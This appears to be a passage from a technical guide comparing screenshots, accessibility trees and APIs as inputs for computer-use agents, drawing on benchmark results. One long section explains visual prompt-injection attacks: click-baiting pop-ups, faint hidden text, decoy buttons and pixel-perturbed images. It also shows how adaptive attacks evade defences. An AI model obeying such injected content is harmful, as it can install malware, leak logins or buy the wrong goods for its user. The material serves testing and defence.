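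The drawbacks of screenshots are less obvious. Text in a tree is exact, while a model reading pixels can misread a digit or take a value from the wrong row. *OS-Omni* lists such misreadings and clicks on neighbouring controls among the common errors of its screenshot agents, most often in dense documents, diagrams and settings pages. Agents also stopped without saving a document when it looked finished.

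Other failures occur when different states look alike in the image, and a sharper image won't help if the screen doesn't show the difference. In OS-Omni's mock bank, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. The shopping agent that can't tell whether an earlier click placed the order has a similar problem.

### TimeWarp's comparison of four inputs

TimeWarp has an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions. Five imitate designs from different periods between the late 1990s and 2025, and the sixth is a plain modern layout. The content and the goals stay the same, so a change in the score comes from the design. Ishmam and Marino tested three small open vision-language models with each of four inputs. These are the average success rates, with the gap between each model's best and worst version in brackets:

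| Input | Qwen-3 VL 8B | Qwen-3 VL 8B Thinking | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 24.3% (7.4) | 12.6% (4.8) | 15.3% (7.2) |
| Accessibility tree | 23.0% (8.1) | 12.8% (7.1) | 18.3% (6.5) |
| Set-of-marks | About 12% (18.8) | 4.8% (11.0) | About 11% (7.4) |
| Plain screenshot | 0.6% (1.0) | 0.8% (1.3) | 8.8% (2.6) |

People completed 97.1%.

The bottom row is not a fair test of acting from pixels. TimeWarp's `click` action accepts only an element's identifier, and no other action clicks at coordinates. The HTML, the tree and the set-of-marks image all show the identifiers, but the plain screenshot doesn't. An agent given only the screenshot could see the search box but could click it only by guessing its identifier number. It could still scroll, open an address or send an answer. Gemma's 8.8% may come from questions with guessable answers, since it did best on the news site, where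 some questions take a yes or no and others ask about articles that don't exist.

The set-of-marks results are more informative, because those agents could use the numbers they saw. With marks, Qwen-3 VL 8B had a success rate of 2.6% on the oldest design, 21.4% on the fourth and 21.0% on the plain modern one. With the accessibility tree, it scored 20.7%, 27.5% and 23.9%. So the marks were nearly as good as the tree on the plain modern design but almost useless on the oldest. Ishmam and Marino attribute the variation to redesigns changing a page's appearance more than its code. The models have probably also seen more modern pages than old ones in training.

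Ishmam and Marino's conclusion that this inconsistency makes set-of-marks unsuitable for deployment seems too strong. Gemma's results varied barely more with marks than with text, and all three models are far weaker than those in current products. Some of the variation with text could also be chance, because each version's score is based on only about a hundred goals.

Text-only agents can also do worse when a site changes. Without special training, Qwen-3 4B, a text-only model, scored 22.0% on the oldest design and 18.8% on the fifth when it read the tree. After training on the oldest design alone, it scored 23.0% there and 9.7% on the fifth. Training on five versions raised its success on the sixth, which it had not seen, to 29.7%. A company that trains a text-only agent on the current version of its website should therefore expect it to do worse after a redesign.

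### When numbered boxes help

The harness has to know where the controls are to draw the boxes for set-of-marks. According to Wang and colleagues, the harness in the original OSWorld baseline took the elements from accessibility data and converted the number the model chose into a screen position. A control missing from that data gets no box, so marks made this way help least on a canvas, where the agent most needs the image.

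The element numbers can also confuse the model. In one TimeWarp run, the thinking version of Qwen typed "Brazil" into a search box and then needed to pick a suggestion. It tried element 53, which the browser rejected as not visible. Its reasoning then went back and forth over whether 53 was the suggestion or a piece of script until it ran out of tokens for that step.

OS-Omni leaves marks out of its standard tests because they can clutter the image and draw the model towards irrelevant controls, but it suggests using them as a diagnostic. If an agent fails with a plain screenshot and succeeds with marks, it probably chose the right action but couldn't locate its target. If it fails with both, better grounding is unlikely to be enough. A designer can run this cheap test before paying for a model with better vision.

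### Models trained to act from screenshots

Success on desktop tasks has risen very quickly. In 2024, the best model that *OSWorld* tested completed 12.24% of its tasks, against 72.36% for people, and the main difficulties were grounding and knowing how to operate the software. In July 2025, the researchers repaired faulty tasks and released the result as OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results kept by a company that makes computer-use agents, records whether each system used an accessibility tree or could run code. The table combines some of its entries from 7 August 2026 with the results for Qwen-CUA:

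| System | Accessibility tree | Can run code | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | No | Yes | 90.2% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | No | No | 87.6% |
| Qwen-CUA | No | No | 86.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | No | No | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | No | 83.4% |
| AutoGLM-OS 9B, August 2025 | Yes | Yes | 47.3% |

AutoGLM-OS is the highest entry that used a tree. It is a small model from a year earlier, so its low position is weak evidence about the value of trees. A version from the following month didn't use a tree and scored 48.0% with the same number of steps. The leaderboard shows that a strong model can do most of these short tasks without a tree. It can't show whether the same model would do better with one, because hardly anyone has submitted a strong model that uses a tree.

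Training explains at least part of the difference from TimeWarp. *Qwen-CUA* trained its model on about 40,000 tasks whose results a program could check, and rewarded it according to the final state of the computer. The model never received page source, a tree or a task-specific API. Under the same mouse-and-keyboard conditions, the general model Qwen3.7 scored 73.3% on OSWorld-Verified, about 13 points less than the Qwen-CUA model.

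Longer tasks are harder for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original OSWorld tasks. Agents work on them from screenshots, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* page. Qwen-CUA-Max fully completed 21.2% of the tasks and scored 53.3% with partial credit. As of 3 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest partial-credit score on Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), at 77.9%. The leaderboard does not record the input each model used.

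The reasons agents fail have also changed. In June 2026, *OSWorld 2.0* reported that leading agents handled individual controls well but lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They did worst when success depended on hidden state. A better view of the screen would fix few of these errors.

### The same input on six platforms

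OS-Omni uses screenshots for its main results because every platform can supply them. A benchmark that used accessibility trees would partly measure how well each application's developers had labelled their controls. That is a good reason to use screenshots when comparing platforms, but it doesn't apply to an agent that works in one well-labelled application.

The first release has 300 tasks, with 48 on each platform and 12 that combine a desktop with a phone. The agents could use up to 300 steps on a single platform. These are the success rates of the three best models, all working from screenshots alone:

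| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| Web | 76.9% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 66.7% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Desktop and phone | 83.3% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 50.0% |

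All three models beat people on Linux but scored far below them on iOS and macOS. Each task is worth about 2 points on a single platform and 8 points in the last row, so the small differences mean little. The large differences show that a high score from screenshots on one system doesn't carry over to another. Part of the reason may be that the models are more familiar with Linux, the usual system for such benchmarks. Touch controls such as picker wheels may also contribute.

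Smaller models did much worse. Qwen 3.8 27B solved 1.2% on average, and the 9B version solved nothing. TimeWarp's advice to prefer text still seems right for designers who have to use models that small.

OS-Omni's software can also supply the tree alone or both inputs together, but the published results don't cover either option. The results therefore can't show what a tree would have added on iOS, where the need looks greatest.

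### What an agent lost without its screenshots

Wang and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison. Their system lets a general agent run code, use the accessibility tree, and use the screen through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. They removed one of these methods at a time from an agent running GPT-5.4 and tested it on the original OSWorld tasks.

| What the agent could use | Score | Steps per task | Time per task | Cost per task |
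|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, tree and screen | 65.6% | 28.6 | 351 seconds | $2.52 |
| Code and tree | 66.1% | 32.2 | 352 seconds | $2.45 |
| Code and screen | 62.8% | 33.3 | 402 seconds | $2.82 |

Without screenshots, the agent needed 12% more steps, but its score stayed within the normal variation between runs. It took the same time and cost 7 cents less. Removing the tree lowered the score by 2.8 points, or about ten tasks in 360, and made the agent slower and more expensive.

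For this model and these tasks, screenshots were not worth including. That result may not generalise, because the agent could run code throughout and so could often read or change a file without looking at any window. The experiment also removed the mouse together with the screenshots, though a designer could keep one without the other.

The decision also depends on the model. When calling either the tree or the screen, GPT-5.4 chose the tree 80% of the time, Grok 4.7 68% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 51%, while Claude Opus 5.5 chose the screen 94% of the time. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the removal test with Claude, but it would probably have lost more without screenshots than GPT-5.4 did.

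In 29% to 31% of the tasks where the other three models used the screen at all, they took screenshots but carried out every action through the tree. In one task, the tree omitted a value that the agent had entered, but the value was visible in a screenshot.

With all three channels, Claude Opus 5 earned 72.1% of the available marks on OSWorld 2.0, at $22.67 per task. The official result, from a loop of screenshots and mouse actions, was 68.3% at $28.43. The harness changed along with the inputs, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the tree.

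### What current products read

Makers have not settled on one input. These systems all date from 2025 or 2026:

| System | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Qwen-CUA | Screenshots only |
| CUA Driver, an open-source desktop tool | Accessibility tree and screenshot together by default |
| Playwright MCP, Microsoft's browser tool | Accessibility snapshots with element references |
| Hybrid Computer Use | Code output, a shortened tree and screenshots, as the model chooses |
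| OpenGCUA | Code output, and a screenshot when the model requests one |

The Qwen team has also used its model in an internal Chrome deployment, where the user confirms consequential actions. The descriptions of CUA Driver and Playwright MCP come from Wang and colleagues, who cite the tools' documentation.

Benchmark entries only partly show which inputs the large commercial products use. Anthropic's Claude models are listed on the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard without an accessibility tree, but a browser product built on the same model may read the page's text as well as screenshots. In the traffic study described earlier, some agents moved around a page in ways that suggested they had access to the DOM. A maker can also change a product's inputs in an update without telling its users.

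A buyer who can't see the prompt can still use a version of the code-word test for hidden text. The buyer puts one code word in a photo without alternative text and another in a label that doesn't appear on screen, then asks the agent to report every code word on the page. If the agent reports the word in the photo, it has access to the image. Reporting the word in the label shows that it reads the page's text in some form. A missing word proves less, since the agent may have received it and ignored it.

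### When a screenshot pays for itself

The decision starts with the list of states drawn up at the beginning of the design process. If the right action depends on a colour, a chart, an overlapping element or a canvas, the agent needs a screenshot, at least for that step. If the tree contains every state on the list, a screenshot is worth adding only if it makes the agent faster or more reliable.

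Suppose a screenshot takes 1,500 tokens, a task takes ten steps, and input tokens cost $1 per million, as in the earlier example with HTML. One new screenshot per step adds 15,000 tokens, or 1.5 cents per task. If the screenshots raise the success rate by 2 percentage points, each additional completed task costs 75 cents. If the harness keeps every earlier screenshot in the prompt, the model processes 55 images instead of 10, and each additional completed task costs about $4.10. Reusing the processing of earlier screenshots would lower that cost. Keeping old screenshots can therefore cost more than adding new ones, so a designer should test the two separately.

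The test should run the intended model on the real tasks, once with the tree alone and once with the screenshot added. A third run with only the screenshot is worthwhile if the model's makers trained it to work that way. The agent's available actions have to match the input, or the result will be as misleading as TimeWarp's 0.6%. An agent that sees only pixels needs to be able to click on coordinates, and the harness has to scale them correctly.

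Sending a screenshot only when the agent requests one saves money on steps that involve files or data. In *OpenGCUA* (2026), the agent writes a script at each step, and the next observation includes an image only if the script asked for one. But the agent has to know that it needs to look, and nothing in the checkout page's tree would prompt it to check for a banner over the Buy button. The harness can also take a screenshot without a request after a failed click, when the tree contains an unnamed control or a canvas, and before any payment.

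## Testing for deception in the screen image

An agent that reads only screenshots never receives hidden labels or metadata, but it does receive everything in the image. On the checkout page, that includes the seller's photo and the marketing firm's banner. Four kinds of deception can reach an agent this way:

| Deception | Example on the checkout page | What a customer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous pop-up | A banner that orders the reader to click on it | An obvious nuisance |
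| Ordinary-looking deceptive design | Express delivery, already ticked | A normal form, which may mislead the customer too |
| Faint text | A command in almost-white letters on white | A blank area |
| Computed image change | A mug photo with slightly altered pixels | A mug |

### Why a screenshot differs from what a person sees

A screenshot stores three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, for red, green and blue. If the background is 255 and a letter is 243, the file contains that difference and a model may be able to use it. A person sees the same letter on a display that may be dim or reflective, and human eyes are poor at detecting low contrast. According to *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, people generally can't see text drawn at less than about 5% opacity under normal viewing conditions.

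Phone screenshots also include pixels that the user can't see, because the screenshot is a full rectangle but the display has rounded corners and often a hole for the camera.

### Conspicuous pop-ups

Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, tested pop-ups that they expected experienced users to recognise and ignore. Each had a heading related to the user's task, an instruction to click and an OK button. Agents that used set-of-marks also read the accessibility tree, which contained text matching the pop-up. The researchers ran five models from 2024 on 50 easy tasks from OSWorld and 72 from VisualWebArena. Liu and colleagues point out that this attack changed the screenshots directly, not the pages.

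The agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps where one appeared. The clicks had no effect, but they used up steps. For GPT-4 Turbo with set-of-marks, success on the OSWorld tasks fell from 52% to 8%.

The researchers then varied the pop-up. The table gives the share of steps in which the agent clicked on it, with GPT-4 Turbo on OSWorld and GPT-4o on VisualWebArena:

| Version of the pop-up | OSWorld, screenshot only | OSWorld, marks and tree | VisualWebArena, marks and tree |
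|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 92% | 62% |
| Heading based on a guess at the user's task | 54% | 34% | 8% |
| Virus warning as the heading | 90% | 58% | 1% |
| "Advertisement" in place of "OK" | 67% | 78% | 57% |
| No text in the tree | Not applicable | 68% | 43% |
| Blank | 2% | 4% | 0% |

The agents were responding to the words, since they almost never clicked on a blank pop-up. Removing the text from the tree lowered the click rate by about 20 points, so both the tree and the screen image contributed. In the original tests, the attacker knew what the user had asked for. Attackers who had to guess this from the screen succeeded much less often, especially on VisualWebArena, but still often enough on OSWorld to be dangerous.

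When the pop-up asked for a click without saying where, the screenshot-only agent clicked on it in 11% of steps, against 73% for the OSWorld agent with marks. The researchers attribute the low rate to the agent's difficulty locating the pop-up. The result is misleading because current models locate controls far better and poor aim would no longer protect them.

A general instruction to ignore pop-ups made almost no difference. Repeating a warning at every step reduced clicks to 5.9% of steps, but the agent still clicked at least once in 32% of tasks. The share of tasks is the better measure of risk if a single click can install malware.

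### Pop-ups that look routine

Defences have become better at stopping openly malicious pop-ups. VPI-Bench places explicit harmful instructions in pop-ups, emails and chat messages. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* that several defences cut the success of VPI-Bench's pop-ups to nearly zero.

The AdaptiveVPI benchmark uses pop-ups that look like routine security checks, sign-in notices or permission requests. The harm comes from the button's destination, which is in the page's code but not in the screenshot. A sign-in notice that leads to the shop and one that leads to an attacker can therefore produce the same screenshot, a case of harmful aliasing.

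The benchmark combines ten websites, six pop-ups and three attack goals: making the agent download a file, enter login details or grant a permission. Both test agents used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. One received only screenshots, while the other also received a list of the page's interactive elements, with their roles and labels but not their link addresses. An attack succeeded if the agent completed the harmful action before any alarm was raised.

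The researchers first used fixed pop-ups, then let a second model revise each one over up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defence. These are the attack success rates for the three defences that had some effect on the fixed pop-ups:

| Defence | Screenshot agent, fixed | Screenshot agent, adapted | Agent with element list, fixed | Agent with element list, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | Not tested | 89.3% | Not tested |
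| SnapGuard, which inspects the image | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction, which compares each action with the user's task | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| Examples of safe behaviour in the prompt | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |

The adapted attacks succeeded about 92% of the time against each agent, averaged over all the defences. SnapGuard's good result with fixed pop-ups was partly luck, because nearly all its alarms came from a check of image complexity that the plain borders in the screenshots happened to trigger. DeAction worked best for the agent with the element list, but it raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

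The researchers also retrained WARD, another detector, on their attack pages. It then stopped all the fixed attacks, but it also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot agent and 77% for the other agent. An agent protected this way could therefore hardly use sites that show such pop-ups.

The success rates are probably higher than they would be on working websites, because the page behind each pop-up was only a picture and the pop-up had a single button, so the agent had little else to click. The comparison between fixed and adapted attacks is more informative, because the pages had the same limitation in both cases. A defence tested only against fixed attacks may be much weaker than its score suggests.

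### Deceptive design, with people for comparison

Deceptive design often fools people as well, so a test of agents needs a human baseline. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) built 600 tasks on generated websites and took another 100 from saved copies of real ones. Every generated task had a version without the deceptive element. The researchers recruited 200 people, gave them the same instructions as the agents and did not mention deception.

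On the clean versions, the agents completed at least 98.7% of tasks and never produced the deceptive outcome. On the deceptive versions, agents produced it in 60% to 79% of attempts, compared with 31% for people. The rates were similar on the real sites, at 55% to 71% for agents and 33% for people. The real-site results are important because the researchers had used an agent to help make the generated designs more difficult, which could have tuned those designs to deceive agents.

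The results on generated sites varied by tactic:

| Tactic | People | GPT-5 | o3 in Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding items or fees without asking | 55% | 63% | 50% |
| False urgency | 23% | 77% | 50% |
| Misleading wording or emphasis | 23% | 51% | 56% |
| Claims about what other people do | 18% | 89% | 60% |
| Obstacles in the way of the user's choice | 44% | 96% | 86% |
| Unwanted steps presented as required | 34% | 65% | 67% |

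People were about as bad as the agents at noticing added items, so a user asked to review the basket may not catch them. Claims about popularity deceived few people but most agents.

Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to deceptive designs. The designs' success rate rose from 38.5% to 73.7% as the Qwen2.5-VL models grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. It also rose from 37.6% to 71.2% when Gemini 2.5 Flash had more tokens for reasoning, but o3 showed no such increase.

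Greater competence could explain part of the rise. The smallest Qwen model completed 11.7% of tasks, and in at least half of its attempts it neither completed the task nor fell for the design. It may often have failed before the deception could work. So may Gemini with the smallest reasoning budget, which did neither in at least 46% of attempts. Separating competence from susceptibility to deception would require reporting each model's results on the clean pages.

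Giving the agents a description of deceptive tactics raised average task success from 23.4% to 42.6%, and adding a second model to point out suspicious elements raised it to 58.3%. A newer defence, Veer, changes the state of the page before the agent acts. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) reports one deceptive outcome for Veer in 315 configurations of WebDecept, another set of deceptive pages. Average rates of deceptive outcomes for the other systems ranged from 9.5% to 38.1%.

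DECEPTICON didn't include agents that read only text, so it can't show whether screenshots made agents easier to deceive. The effect probably depends on the tactic, because an accessibility tree omits colour and size but keeps misleading wording, false reviews and pre-ticked boxes.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on visual emphasis in *Visual Authority Drift*. Their agents had to grant an app only the permissions it needed for a task. When the page highlighted and preselected an option that granted too much, all three agents still completed 98% to 100% of the tasks that needed one permission, but they chose the correct permission in only 12% to 40% of runs. GPT6-Luna, the only commercial model of the three, did best. Without the emphasis, the two open models chose correctly 72% and 82% of the time.

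The researchers then had the agent write out the options as text for a second instance of the model, which judged them without seeing the page. If the two disagreed, both reconsidered, and the second instance's choice was final. The share of correct permissions rose to between 96% and 100%. This suggests that a plain list can counter visual emphasis, though the chance to reconsider may also have helped. A list would not help if the labels were false.

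Deceptive elements are common enough that people take them for granted. In *SusBench* (2025), 25 of 29 participants believed that deceptive elements added by the researchers were part of the shopping sites they were using. Designers shouldn't expect users to report such elements as attacks.

### Faint text on phones

*When Agents See Differently* tested content that an app's maker could build into the app before release. The benchmark has 546 tasks in 13 Android apps. The researchers used some of the tasks to prepare the attacks, then tested the attacks on the rest with five agent frameworks and three models.

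Agents that read only text received misleading accessibility data. For agents that used screenshots, the researchers put faint text at the top of the screen and a decoy button where the camera hole would hide it from the user. They counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the decoy within five steps in at least two of three runs.

Across all the agents, 67.2% of tasks in running apps ended in a click on the decoy. That figure combines different inputs and different attacks. Averaging the published results for each agent separately gives:

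| Agent | Input | Misled |
|---|---|---|
| DroidBot-GPT | Text | 46% |
| T3A | Text | 64% |
| AutoDroid | Text | 75% |
| AppAgent | Screenshots | 67% |
| M3A | Both | 84% |

The three text-only agents averaged 62%, slightly below AppAgent, but their rates varied too much to support a general comparison of text and screenshots. M3A's high rate suggests that adding a second input does not by itself make an agent safe.

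None of the 195 participants noticed the faint text unprompted, whether they looked at screenshots (186 people) or used the app on their own phones (nine). After the researchers told the screenshot group where to look, 37% still couldn't see it, and another 22% could see it only by zooming in or raising the brightness. The text differed from its background by 12 levels out of 255. A user watching the agent work would therefore have almost no chance of spotting the cause of a wrong click.

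AutoDroid, one of the text-reading agents, was easier to mislead when its model reasoned more. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it clicked the decoy in 43.3% of supported tasks at the lowest reasoning setting and 79.1% at the highest. Greater competence is a less likely explanation here than in DECEPTICON, because the attack needed only one click. The researchers suggest that a model that reasons for longer may keep treating the planted text as evidence about the task. They tested this on only one model and one agent, so designers should compare reasoning settings on their own agent.

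The problem extends beyond phones. Zhang and colleagues, who made AdaptiveVPI, cite a 2025 report by the browser company Brave about instructions in faint text that reached the AI browser Comet through screenshots.

### Images computed to steer a model

Attackers can also change an image without adding words. If they have a copy of a model's weights, they can calculate how small changes to the pixels affect the model's output and keep adjusting the pixels until the model is likely to choose a particular action. They limit the change to each pixel so that the image still looks normal.

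*EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, later renamed WebInject, that changes pixels across a whole page, shifting each colour value by at most 16 levels. It made agents built on five small open models produce the exact action the attacker wanted in 96% to 98% of tests. The attacker has to control the page and know which model the agent uses. The attacker also needs to know the type of monitor, because monitors convert colours differently and changes that ignored this conversion never worked.

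A seller who can only upload a photo has less control. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, using an attack called WebMirage that alters one product image or profile photo and leaves the rest of the page unchanged. The 2,250 tasks covered 13 public websites and a test shop. In every task, the agent had chosen a different item when the image was unaltered, so a switch to the attacker's item was very likely due to the attack.

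The agents switched in 91.9% of cases, averaged over four agent set-ups. Earlier attacks succeeded in at most 17.4% of cases under the same conditions. With SeeAct, 86.9% of full runs ended with the agent buying, booking or choosing the attacker's item. The image usually still worked when the site rearranged its listings.

The attack succeeded 81% to 94% of the time on close relatives of the model it was made for, but only 5% to 24% of the time on models with a different architecture. Neither study tested closed models, and the open models they used are now old. The danger is therefore clearest for an agent built on a model whose weights anyone can download.

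### Shrinking the screenshot

Downsampling (shrinking) the screenshot might remove faint text and fine pixel changes before the model receives them. *When Agents See Differently* suggests this after observing that small models, such as Gemma 4 E4B, often ignored the faint text, possibly because they compress images more. But its results offer little support for the idea, since M3A clicked the decoy about as often with Gemma (82% of tasks) as with Qwen3.5-Flash (80%). The paper did not test downsampling as a defence.

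Downsampling the screenshot may not do much to remove text that people can't see. Suppose a faint letter has strokes two pixels wide that differ from the background by 12 levels. If the harness halves the width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels, a stroke that fills a block keeps the full difference, and one that straddles two blocks is reduced to 6 levels. Ordinary small print loses contrast in the same proportion, while larger faint letters lose hardly any. Downsampling therefore removes text according to its size as well as its contrast, but the harness should remove only what people can't see.

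Han and colleagues measured three related treatments on product images:

| Treatment | Correct choices without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% |
| Slight blur | 100% | 82.5% |
| JPEG compression | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Moderate noise | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Strong noise | 58.5% | 45.7% |

Slight blur caused no additional task failures but stopped few attacks. The other defenses are hard to justify for most agents. If one task in 1,000 involves an attack image, compression would make about 107 of the 1,000 tasks fail and prevent, on average, a sixth of one attack. Compression could be worthwhile only if an attack did several hundred times as much harm as a failed task.

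An attacker can also prepare for resizing. WebInject's attack took resizing into account, so its success rates are for screenshots the agent had already resized. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by the security company Trail of Bits that shrinking some images for a model makes instructions appear in them.

The designer should therefore choose a resolution mainly for task success. If several sizes work equally well, the designer can pick the one at which the agent reads the smallest amount of faint text.

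### Building the test pages

The designer can measure the gap between what the agent reads and what people notice by repeating the code-word test at each resolution, with words in several sizes and levels of contrast. A few people should look at the page first, without being told what to look for. If the agent reports a word that they miss, an attacker could use the same size and contrast to hide text from people.

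Each test page with a pop-up or deceptive design needs a clean copy to show that the agent can do the task when the deception is removed. The test should check the final basket, permissions and subscriptions as well as task success. If the agent has a defence, the testers should rewrite the pop-ups after seeing what the defence blocks. They should also count false alarms on ordinary cookie banners and sign-in notices.

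Deception by computed images is harder to test for without specialist help. For an agent built on an open model, it may be worth asking a security team to run a published attack on the exact model and harness. Randomly altering a few photos would not test for the same attack, which depends on changes calculated for that model.

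## Using a structured API instead of the page

A single call to a structured API can replace a dozen steps on the page. But the agent can perform only the operations the API supports, and the responses can still contain text written by other people.

### What the agent receives

Developers usually call an operation that an agent can use a tool. Before the agent's first step, the harness adds each tool's name, description and arguments to the prompt. A shop could offer this one:

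```json
{"name": "buy_item",
 "description": "Orders an item and charges the saved card.",
 "inputSchema": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "sku": {"type": "string"},
     "quantity": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1},
     "max_total": {"type": "number"},
     "deliver_by": {"type": "string", "format": "date"}},
   "required": ["sku", "quantity", "max_total"]}}
```

The model decides from the name and description whether to use the tool. The schema gives the type of each argument, such as a whole number for the quantity. The model writes the arguments, the harness sends the call, and the reply becomes the next observation:

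```json
{"order_id": "A-9153", "status": "placed",
 "total": 18.00, "delivery_date": "2026-12-11"}
```

Buying a blue mug through a shop's web page could take an agent twelve steps: open the shop, search for the mug, open its page, choose blue, set the quantity, add it to the basket, open the basket, go to the checkout, confirm the address, choose a delivery method, close the banner and press Buy. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, a single API call is equally reliable, and the agent can't recover from a mistake, it completes 78% of purchases through the page and 98% through the API.

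The call also avoids two problems with the checkout page. If the price rises after the agent checks it, the shop can reject the order for exceeding `max_total`. The order number confirms that the purchase went through, so the agent has no reason to order again. The agent still has to find the right item number before making the call.

### Browsing and APIs on the same websites

*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared three GPT-4o agents on WebArena. One browsed with the accessibility tree, one wrote Python code to call the sites' APIs, and one could do both. In one task, which was to count a user's commits (saved changes) to a software project, the browsing agent scrolled past other people's commits until it ran out of steps, then answered zero. The API agent found the number with three lines of code.

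| Site | API operations | Browsing | API | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code hosting | 988 | 12.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Map | 53 | 20.2% | 45.4% | 45.9% |
| Shop | 556 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| Shop administration | 556 | 22.0% | 20.3% | 41.2% |
| Forum | 31 | 10.4% | 18.9% | 51.9% |
| All tasks, including those across sites | | 14.8% | 29.2% | 38.9% |

The number of operations in an API did not reliably predict success. The map's API had only 53, but they were well documented and covered most of the tasks. The forum's API at first had 18, none of them for voting on a post. After the researchers added 13 more, without consulting the benchmark's tasks, the API agent's success rate on the forum rose from 9.4% to 18.9%.

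On the forum, the mixed agent's success rate was higher than those of the browsing and API agents added together (29.3%), so even choosing the better of those two for each task would not have matched it. The mixed agent could combine both methods within a task. For example, to delete a product's negative reviews from the shop, it found the product's address through the API and then worked on the page, because the API had no operation for reviews. Some of its advantage over the browsing agent may come from being able to run code.

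The API agent did not always finish tasks in a few steps. Tasks solvable through the API needed 2.1 calls on average, but the agent took 7.8 steps per task because it also looked up documentation, corrected errors and checked its results.

The API's 14-point advantage over browsing with GPT-4o is out of date, because agents have since become much better at using pages. The effect of operations missing from the API has lasted longer.

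### Adding tools to desktop tasks

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) added 158 tools to the OSWorld desktop tasks and let agents choose at each step between a tool and the mouse and keyboard. With the tools, the success rate of OpenAI's o3 rose from 8.3% to 20.4% with a limit of 15 steps, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose only from 40.1% to 43.3% with a limit of 50. Tools probably help most when steps are limited, since one call to install an editor extension replaced at least four actions on the screen. However, the two models also differ in other ways.

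These gains may be larger than a designer would get from ready-made tools. Jia and colleagues produced 72 of their candidate tools from code that o3 had written to solve the benchmark's own tasks, though reviewers removed tools that suited only one task.

The paper also reports a "tool invocation rate" of only 36.3% for the strongest models. By the definition in *OSWorld-MCP*, a task counts toward this rate only if the agent completes it and also makes the right choice about using tools. A model that completes 43% of tasks therefore can't score above 43%, however often it calls tools. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), a study of why agents leave tools unused, instead treats the rate as the share of tasks in which the models call tools. It also cites a report that simply adding tools can hurt a screen agent's performance, so a designer should test the agent with and without them.

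### When the operations are incomplete

Two tests replaced the screen with commands that the agent calls by name. *OpenComputer* (2026) also let the command agent run its own code. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let it make changes only through a set of commands prepared for each application. The 440 tasks in *GUI vs. CLI* had the same goals, starting states and final checks for the screen agent and the command agent.

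| Test | Model | Screen | Commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenComputer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.0% | 67.2% |
| GUI vs. CLI | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GUI vs. CLI | Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| GUI vs. CLI | GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| GUI vs. CLI | GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 48.2% |
| GUI vs. CLI, with missing operations added | GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 69.3% |

The task sets differ, but the results suggest that being able to write code makes up for many missing operations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 24 points lower on the stricter test than on OpenComputer when using the screen, and 42 points lower when using commands.

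When Zhou and colleagues added the missing operations, GPT-5.5 improved by 21 points to 69.3%. They used the final checks to decide what to add, so this score is closer to an upper limit than to what a designer should expect. They also examined 80 failures of the original command agent and attributed 94% to gaps or faults in the commands. Some commands did not match their documentation, so an agent could follow it correctly and still produce the wrong file. In other cases, the agent had to guess a default that the application would have filled in for someone using the screen, such as the name of a new object.

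In OpenComputer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 141 seconds per task with commands and 622 with the screen. Commands may therefore be a good choice for a designer who can accept a success rate 6 points lower.

Other comparisons favour the API or find little difference. In *PPT-Eval* (2026), an agent that edited PowerPoint files through code succeeded on 62% of tasks, against 39% to 45% for three leading screen agents, even though the screen gave access to more features. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested the same model with either a screen interface or an API that had the same underlying operations. On four tasks, including finding a route through a building and marking objects in a video, the model scored between 1.4 points lower and 4.0 points higher with the API than with the screen. Together, these results suggest that an interface's coverage now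 matters more than whether it is a screen or an API.

### When the data is better than the picture

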